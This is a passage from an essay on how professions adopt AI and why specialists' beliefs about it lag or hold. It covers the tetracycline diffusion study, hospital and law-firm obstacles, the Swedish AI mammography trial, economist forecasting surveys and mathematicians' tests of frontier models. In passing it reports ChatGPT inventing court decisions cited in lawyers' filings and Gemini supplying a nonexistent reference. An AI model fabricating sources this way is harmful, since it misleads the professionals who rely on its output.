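Bass later helped extend the model to products that come in generations, such as computer chips, by giving each generation its own curve. If doctors had to adopt each AI model separately, fewer than 4% would have adopted a given model by the end of its first year, and several newer ones would be out by then. In practice, a vendor usually swaps the new model into a product that people already have. People who used the old model then start using the new one automatically, though their opinions may not carry over.

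Formal evidence also goes out of date, because a generative AI model can change daily (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Waiting for trials, and then for respected colleagues to act on them, is therefore a poor way for a profession to judge a chatbot, though it is sensible for a drug.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

The most famous study of how a profession adopts something new concerns tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, sociologists at Columbia University, had interviewers ask 228 doctors in four small Illinois cities which colleagues they discussed medicine with and which they went to for advice. Researchers also searched prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became the standard evidence that doctors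 learn from one another and that a new practice spreads through a profession like an infection.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, found another explanation in Lederle's marketing. In the drug's first year, Lederle sent every physician in the United States 105 mailings and placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its sales representatives visited practically every doctor. If many doctors start prescribing a drug in the same few months, they may be copying each other, or they may all be responding to the same campaign. Van den Bulte and Lilien use an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain, not because they are imitating each other.

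To separate the two explanations, they followed 121 of the doctors over 17 months and estimated each non-prescriber's chance of starting tetracycline in a given month. Without advertising in the model, a doctor whose contacts had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of starting as a doctor none of whose contacts had. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, letting the effect of old advertisements fade by a quarter each month. The influence of colleagues was no longer significant on any of their four measures, but the effect of Lederle's advertising was.

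This doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. Advertising rose over the same months as the share of colleagues who had adopted, so the data can't separate their effects very well. Comparing doctors within the same month gives better evidence, because the advertising figures are the same for all of them. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite two earlier reanalyses that in effect did this, and neither found that doctors with more adopters among their contacts were significantly more likely to adopt.

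The doctors' own accounts suggest that they tended to learn about tetracycline from sales representatives but relied more on colleagues when deciding whether to use it. Of these doctors, 52% first heard of the drug from a representative and only 10% from a colleague. But colleagues were the most common last source of information before a doctor adopted it (28%), and representatives were among the least common (5%). Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their method could miss this, because it treats learning about a drug and deciding to use it as one step. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded that contagion was not the main force behind tetracycline's spread. A later study of physicians in Manhattan, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, found that both marketing and nearby colleagues affected whether a doctor adopted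 a drug, and that colleagues' influence added about 11% to the effect of marketing.

Professionals were therefore learning about new tools from the people who sold them long before legal AI vendors published their own comparisons. Even the Columbia study known for its emphasis on colleagues' influence began as market research. Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and the researchers turned that question into a sociological study.

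Tetracycline also shows how quickly a profession can adopt something new when there are few obstacles. It did well on all five of Rogers's attributes. It was closely related to drugs doctors already used, it had fewer side effects at the same price, and a doctor could try it on one patient and see the result within days. By the end of the 17 months, 105 of the 121 doctors had prescribed it. Doctors could drop a drug just as fast. In the summer of 1952, after warnings about side effects, the antibiotic Chloromycetin's share of the market for such drugs fell from 38% to 5% in four months.

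Each doctor decided alone, without signing a contract or reconfiguring a computer system, while a hospital that buys AI has to do both and decide collectively. Fast adoption did not always reflect good judgment. In a study of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina in the 1950s, two-thirds gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection without trying to find out whether it was bacterial, though antibiotics do nothing against viruses.

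### What holds institutions back

When the AMA asked physicians in 2024 about barriers to digital health tools in general, 63% named high costs and 51% named the difficulty of integrating them with other systems. Only 29% named a lack of evidence that the tools worked, and the same share named colleagues' resistance to change. These answers fit the institutional view, though physicians may prefer to blame budgets rather than themselves. Five kinds of obstacle come up repeatedly in medicine and law.

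The first is liability. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three Butler Snow lawyers and removed them from the case *Johnson v. Dunn* because their filings cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Only one of the three had used ChatGPT, but the others had let the filings go out under their names without checking the citations. A senior partner who has never used a chatbot therefore has good reason to worry about how junior lawyers use one.

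Hospitals have a similar problem. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, says they have a legal duty to find and manage risks to patients, and recommends that they define who is accountable for an AI tool throughout its life. This is sensible advice, but it means every new version may create more work. A hospital that has just finished checking one model has an incentive to keep it, even when a better one is available.

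Client confidentiality also slows lawyers' use of AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued an ethics opinion advising lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what its users type. It said that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A British tribunal has said that uploading confidential client material to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts it in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege. A firm can avoid most of these problems by buying a product whose vendor promises not to train on clients' documents, so the delay comes mainly from lawyers waiting for their firm to buy one.

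Licensing rules limit what AI may do, however well it does it. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists bans on practicing law without a license, and limits on which kinds of organization may sell legal services, as the first of three bottlenecks between AI's abilities and cheaper help for consumers. These rules slow licensed lawyers much less, since lawyers may use AI if they take responsibility for the result. But the rules also protect lawyers from competitors who might otherwise force them to learn what AI can do.

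Purchasing is the best-documented of the five. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the public health service, started a £21 million program to bring AI for diagnosing chest conditions, including lung cancer, to 66 hospital trusts. Researchers led by University College London followed the first stages. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*. The work included choosing selection panels, assessing bids and signing contracts, after which hospitals still had to connect the AI to their systems, according to the study, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. The program had money and national backing, and hospital leaders wanted it to succeed, so it is hard to blame the delay on doctors who doubted the technology.

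Even a working tool may change little if the rest of the organization stays the same. The LungIMPACT trial, in five NHS trusts, tested AI that flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read those first. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* reports that this sped up one part of the process but did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. The trial left the usual path of care unchanged. If patients then wait weeks for a scan and an appointment, reading their X-rays a few days sooner makes little difference. A doctor in one of those hospitals could rightly say that AI had not helped her patients while knowing very little about what it can do.

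The last obstacle is hourly billing. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour for a document that takes her ten hours, and AI cuts this to four. Her fee falls from $4,000 to $1,600, and unless she can fill the other six hours with paid work, the client gets all the benefit. If she charged a fixed fee of $4,000, she would keep the benefit herself.

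The evidence that hourly billing discourages lawyers from using AI is thin. All 40 of the large firms that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology had used legal AI in 2025, and firms of that size do much of their work by the hour. Clients who know about AI may also refuse to pay for ten hours of work that it could shorten. Hourly billing probably affects how thoroughly lawyers use AI more than whether their firms buy it.

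### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have turned this way of thinking into a general account of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They consider AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They mean that its large economic and social effects will take decades, because it has to go through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

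Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which organizations and laws adapt to it. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to take up the tool en masse is diffusion. Faster invention does not shorten the later stages. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around electric motors.

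Narayanan and Kapoor expanded on this in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that earlier technology has already sped up much of what AI can do, so the steps that still hold up a profession's work tend to be ones that AI doesn't touch, as in the lung cancer trial. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce documents in half the time, they may produce twice as many.

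Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think institutions are sometimes wrong to be slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they criticize people who treat existing professions and processes as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. They write that slowing change can give people time to shape it, but they object to bans on AI legal advice and to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also think AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

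The argument is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any amount of progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example if AI starts to improve itself. He also doubted that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

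### Fast spread and stale beliefs

One objection to this view is that AI would have spread more slowly if institutions were a major obstacle. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and most American doctors and Texas attorneys now say they use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also reject the comparison with social networks that took longer to reach 100 million users, because a social network is of little use until your friends join.

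Some of this reply is now out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its early surge. It now has more than 900 million weekly users. The 1% figure comes from a time when users had to choose a thinking model themselves, and as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing for users. The number of people who use AI has grown about as fast as its enthusiasts say.

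The point about what people use AI for has held up better, since doctors still use it far less for help with diagnosis than for summaries and paperwork. Iowa farmers took up hybrid corn in a similar way in the 1930s. Most planted it on only part of their land in the first years, though a count of adopters would have included them all.

A survey that lists many uses of AI can also report high overall adoption when each use is rare. The AMA asked about 17 uses. If 7% of doctors had adopted each one, independently of the others, 71% would have adopted at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁷). In fact, the average use was about twice as common as that, and the same doctors tended to adopt several. A headline such as "72% of physicians use AI" can still be true even if most physicians have never tried it on most of their work.

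The narrow uses spread first because they face fewer institutional obstacles. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some algorithms that diagnose or treat disease, but Stanford Medicine notes that the agency's authority doesn't extend to administrative software. Illinois allows therapists to use AI for paperwork but not in therapy. A mistake in a billing code is also less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. The rules steer professionals towards the uses that teach them least about what AI can do.

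A doctor who thinks AI is only good for typing up notes may therefore never learn otherwise. When his hospital moves to a better model, his notes may hardly change, because they were already good enough. He can count as an early adopter in surveys and still have the same opinion of AI's medical judgment as in 2023.

In a Danish experiment, workers who learned how much time ChatGPT could save them changed their beliefs but hardly changed their use of it. The institutional view predicts this for people who need an employer's permission or training, because better information doesn't remove those obstacles.

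The institutional view explains slow updating only among people whose employers keep them from trying AI on difficult work. Most AI researchers and superforecasters also underestimated AI's test scores, though they don't need an institution's approval to try a chatbot.

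## The view that specialists are right to be cautious

Some specialists have tried the newest models, need nobody's permission to use them, and still expect AI to change their work slowly. They may be right. On this view, specialists who seem to lag behind AI are often judging its practical effects soundly, and AI insiders mistake that judgment for ignorance of what AI can do.

### Tasks and jobs

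The argument for caution starts with the limits of tests, which cover only a sample of tasks. Someone picks a few hundred questions, decides what counts as a correct answer and gives the model everything it needs. The sample can easily miss rare cases. If a dangerous condition affects one patient in 1,000, a test on 500 randomly chosen patients has a 61% chance of including nobody who has it. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out serious mistakes. A system that makes a serious mistake in 0.6% of cases has about a 5% chance of making none in 500 cases, and a clinic that used it on 20,000 patients a year would face about 120 serious mistakes.

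A job, on the other hand, combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. A tax advisor works out what her client forgot to mention, judges how the tax office will see an unusual deduction, and answers for the return if it is wrong. AI can save her time only on the tasks it does. If preparing returns takes 40% of her week and AI halves that, she saves 20% of the week, minus the time she spends checking its work.

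Finally, specialists know which parts of the job a test leaves out, because they do those parts every day, while AI insiders mostly see the test scores. If this is right, a specialist can consistently believe both that AI will score very well on exams in her field and that her working life will look much the same in five years.

The weakest part of this view is the claim that specialists know better. Virologists overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, and experienced programmers in an early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Knowing a job well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of how AI will affect it. Both groups overestimated AI, though, so more caution would have helped them.

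AI insiders also distinguish between tasks and jobs, at least when a survey prompts them. The machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected machines to do every task better than people 69 years before they could do every occupation. *A major flaw* attributes this gap to wording. One of the researchers it criticizes replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions mean the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, because earlier summaries had shown only the answers about tasks, which give the earlier date.

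### Right once and right every time

Professionals need tools that are right almost every time, and the usual benchmark score doesn't measure that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

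The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on a single try but 63% on the stricter measure.

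If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. A user can learn to work around a predictable weakness, but these weaknesses are hard to find. Each of the 12 best models, when it made any mistake in a set, usually failed on just one variant and got the other three right every time. If AI's mistakes in legal work follow the same pattern, a lawyer who has checked its work on three nearly identical leases can't assume that its work on the fourth is correct.

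These results don't show how often AI fails in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which matters more to a radiologist than to a tax advisor. Individuals working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people could answer. Nobody measured whether people would keep answering correctly across variants and repeated tries. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a score of 97% overstates how far a professional can rely on AI, but it doesn't show that a colleague would be more reliable.

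### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had more than 400, 55% more than in 2016, and American training programs offered a record number of places. European screening programs can't find enough radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports a shortage and projects that their workload will grow because new guidelines extend screening to more age groups. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to have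 two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), as European guidelines recommend. If medical schools had stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, these shortages would be worse.

Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. That narrower claim was much closer to the truth. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested on chest X-rays was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a commercial system that read mammograms better than 61% of 101 radiologists, without seeing the earlier images that radiologists normally use for comparison.

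The same recommendations summarize a review of 16 studies in which AI's advantage over radiologists depended on the setting. In reader studies, where radiologists work through a prepared set of images, AI had an 87% chance of ranking a woman with cancer above a woman without it, compared with 81% for the radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made on consecutive women in real screening programs, the two did about equally well. Prepared sets usually contain far more cancers than a normal week's work, and no patient depends on the answers, so radiologists may read them differently.

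Something similar happened with Google's mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them, with slightly more false alarms. Both figures are low partly because the count includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a scan because the new data differed so much from the old. A hospital that kept the original threshold would have sent the wrong number of women for further tests.

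### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on how AI affects radiologists' work comes from Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The AI analyzes images and is not a language model.

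*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

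The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a 12% difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse. It narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more with AI.

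AI helps radiologists find more cancers at screening, but nobody has yet shown that this saves lives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Radiologists would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next appointment, and some might never have done any harm. The panel still thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

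The trial supports the cautious view in that AI, though good at the task, helped radiologists rather than replacing them, and at least one still read every mammogram. The trial also shows that specialists can change their minds quickly when the evidence concerns their own work. The expert panel called it a milestone, and many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers think the results could justify using the method elsewhere, particularly where staff are short.

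Caution was reasonable when only the trial's interim results were available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). A radiologist who read this in 2023 could fairly conclude that AI-supported screening was safe but not yet that it was better. According to the review, the evidence of benefit is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags something for a doctor to look at. A radiologist who is enthusiastic about AI in screening has no equally good trial to cite for open-ended diagnosis.

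### Watson for Oncology

Doctors also remember products that failed. After IBM's Watson computer system won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company set out to adapt it to advise on cancer treatment. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped train Watson for Oncology, and IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent $62 million on a separate Watson project and then shelved it. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology. Its trainers had used a small number of invented patients instead of real records. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

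The doctors who distrusted Watson judged it more accurately than the hospital managers who bought it, and they have good reason to be suspicious of the next vendor. But Watson failed for lack of capability, reportedly giving bad advice on the very task IBM built it for, so it is poor support for the argument about tasks and jobs. Like Epic's sepsis model, it also provides almost no evidence about today's language models.

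### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to change growth very little, which can make them look like the profession furthest behind. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they expect this because they underestimate the technology. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They paid respondents, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

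Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, but people did not have to be using AI for that work. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario and forecast the American economy, overall and under each scenario.

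| | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress (47.4% and 14.0%), almost the same as the AI specialists. Yet their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. That was still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, which were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

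Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected changes that have some precedent. Growth would reach 3.5% by the late 2040s, a little below the average for 1951 to 1973. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%, a share they last held in the 1930s. The share of adults who have or want a job would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

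Economists' most common explanation for how such capable AI could add so little growth was slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. This explanation applies the argument about tasks and jobs to a whole country. Economists also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips.

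Two economists can forecast different growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose that Anna and Ben both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but Anna thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and Ben thinks 10%. Anna's average forecast is 3.0% and Ben's is 2.2%. Carla and David both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but Carla expects 7% growth if it happens and David expects 3%. Their average forecasts are also 3.0% and 2.2%, but the gap comes from their disagreement about the effect of rapid progress.

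Karger and colleagues used this distinction to break down the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about the pace of AI progress. So the economists disagreed almost entirely about economics rather than the pace of AI progress. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded the opposite.

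The split has some weaknesses. Two people who imagine rapid progress may have different machines in mind, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar futures. The split also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, but this probably hides little, because economists' growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey may have anchored people to the past by showing them historical graphs beside each question.

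The sample is a larger concern for anyone who wants to know what economists in general think. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey. All but two of the economists were recruited for their work on AI or on growth and technology, and they were younger and less cited than those who did not take part. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference, but people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI have probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues.

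Economists may also be too cautious about AI's practical effect. They expected AI to assist with 10.1% of American work hours by 2030. By Todd's count, a similar measure had already reached 5.7% by the end of 2025, more than half the forecast with four years to go.

### The dispute over the scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, answered a similar question with the same three scenarios. *A major flaw* argues that even the slow scenario is ambitious, so respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described their view. It also argues that seeing three kinds of progress could push everyone's estimates up. One of the LEAP researchers replied that people could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less progress. Some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The critic is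 right that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. To find out, the researchers would have to give different versions to different people.

The other problem was a mistake in the report. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. A blogger known as titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. She should then expect the panel to choose "rapid" with probability

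0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

An honest estimate of 23% becomes 36%. The actual question was even harder because it asked for a share of votes rather than a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The researchers corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They defended the question itself, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if someone eventually rules on whether it happened. They also pointed out that their main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal accepted this as fair.

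The economists' 61.4% is more reliable because Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities. But they also had respondents predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose, and the slowest option was "slow". The economists' 14% for rapid progress may therefore be a little higher than they privately believe.

### Where caution stops being a defense

A specialist can have a good argument that AI will have small effects and still be wrong about what it can do. A radiologist who predicted in 2016 that hospitals would still need her was right, but if she also insisted that software would never match her at spotting a tumor, she was wrong about that. Researchers can separate the two judgments by asking for both forecasts, as Karger and colleagues did. Economists do well by this standard, because they expect about as much progress as AI insiders do and can explain why they still forecast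 ordinary growth. Most of the biologists whose forecasts were too low on the virology test can't defend them this way, because they were asked to predict a test score rather than AI's effects.

The argument also weakens as AI completes longer tasks. When a model could only draft a paragraph, a lawyer did everything else, from finding the facts to noticing that two clauses contradicted each other. A model that can finish a day's work has to do much of that itself, so less of the job falls outside the task. Models are also becoming more reliable. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra fell short of consistent success 17% of the time, compared with 8% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A lawyer still has to answer for a contract however well AI drafts it. But if she only signs what AI has written, her job is very different, and her firm may need fewer lawyers like her.

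Specialists who wait for trials judge AI by old software, which matters more in some fields than others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening (44.5% against 45.0%). A trial of older software is therefore still a fair guide in breast screening, though it would not be for a chatbot.

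Accepting the evidence too late can also harm patients. If the Swedish detection rates hold elsewhere, a program that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers a year with AI. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm, but each year of unnecessary delay means later treatment for many of the others. Health services had a good reason to wait for the final results, but now that those results are available, they need a different reason to keep waiting.

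Training takes even longer to correct. An American radiologist needs at least nine years of medical school and hospital training after college, so a student who starts in 2026 will finish in about 2035. If her medical school plans around its professors' 2024 views of AI, it could prepare her for work that has largely changed. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been harmful in the other direction, so schools need forecasts of both what AI will be able to do and how hospitals will use it.

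Regulators depend on specialists for such forecasts. Officials who relied on the biosecurity experts' estimate of epidemic risk, for example, would have prepared too little, because the experts had missed AI's progress in virology. Governments that read only the median of economists' forecasts run a similar risk. Economists gave rapid progress about one chance in seven, and they were least sure what would happen to jobs in that scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't plan only for the middle of the range.

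## Does hands-on use correct beliefs?

If specialists underrate AI mainly because they have seen only old or restricted versions, those who use the newest models on their own work should have accurate beliefs and revise them soon after each better model comes out. Mathematicians are the best available test of this. Many can try a frontier model on a problem from their own research without asking permission, and since the summer of 2025 a good number have published their opinions of the results, with dates.

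### From contest problems to research

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few forecasters had expected so soon. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats this as the tipping point. Olympiad problems are hard puzzles with known answers, so the result didn't prove that AI could do research. But mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them, and were surprised to find that the models could also help with open questions.

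Ernest Ryu, who works on optimization theory at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to make up his own mind. One evening in October 2025 he gave ChatGPT a problem he had failed to solve several times. The question, from 1983, was whether a particular algorithm for finding the lowest point of a function always settles down instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs, but some of the steps before each mistake were correct and interesting. Ryu checked every answer, kept the good parts and fed them back. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had proved a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.

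A less patient mathematician could have seen the same wrong proofs that evening and concluded that ChatGPT was useless. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that many researchers stop talking to a model once they find that everything it says is slightly wrong. He finds the models' mistakes strange, because no trained person would make so many basic errors and still have subtle, original and correct ideas. What people learn from hands-on use therefore depends partly on how long they keep trying.

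*The Social Proof*, published in December 2025, draws on interviews with 30 mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors. They were irritated by "AI slop" at first, but over the year they came to accept that the models were good for some jobs, such as typesetting notes, writing small programs and proving minor technical results. They still had plenty of complaints. One used Google's Gemini to find a reference that experts couldn't locate for him, but the same answer included another reference that didn't exist.

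The article concluded that AI would take over tedious work in the near term, and that proving new theorems was not the main development. This conclusion was out of date within weeks. In January 2026 Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, and two colleagues posted a paper with a general proof that a version of Gemini had completed from their sketch. The interviews may have accurately described what mathematicians were doing in 2025, but they were a poor guide to what the models would soon do.

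Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, made a better forecast. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, and was right. He had started out as a skeptic and become one of the field's most active users of AI. His forecast is weak evidence that using the tools improved his judgment, because he made it when they were still bad at mathematics, and people remember forecasts partly because they came true.

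### Ten unpublished lemmas

By early 2026 some mathematicians wanted a test of their own. Eleven of them started First Proof, which asked whether AI could prove lemmas, the smaller results that a mathematician needs on the way to a bigger theorem. They chose ten from papers that they had written but not yet released, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. They published the questions on 5 February 2026 and gave everyone about a week. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports these results:

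| Who tried | Lemmas proved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| First Proof team, with the best public models | 2 |
| Team and outside groups combined, using public models | 3 |
| OpenAI | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 (experts disagree about one) |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined | about 8, some only partly |

With only ten questions, a system that could prove half of all such lemmas would still get two or fewer right about 5% of the time. The gap between the public models and the companies' systems is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate. The companies may have used unreleased models, or had many copies of a model check one another's work. They may also have had human help. In Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Michael Harris quotes OpenAI's admission that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and points out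 that the rules forbade such input. Google's team said that no human had intervened.

If the companies' results are roughly right, even careful hands-on use would not have shown a mathematician everything AI could do that February. By testing the best public models herself, she would have learned that they could prove about a fifth of such lemmas, while the companies could already prove half or more with systems they had not released. Her tests could have corrected a belief that was two years old, but not one that was a few months old.

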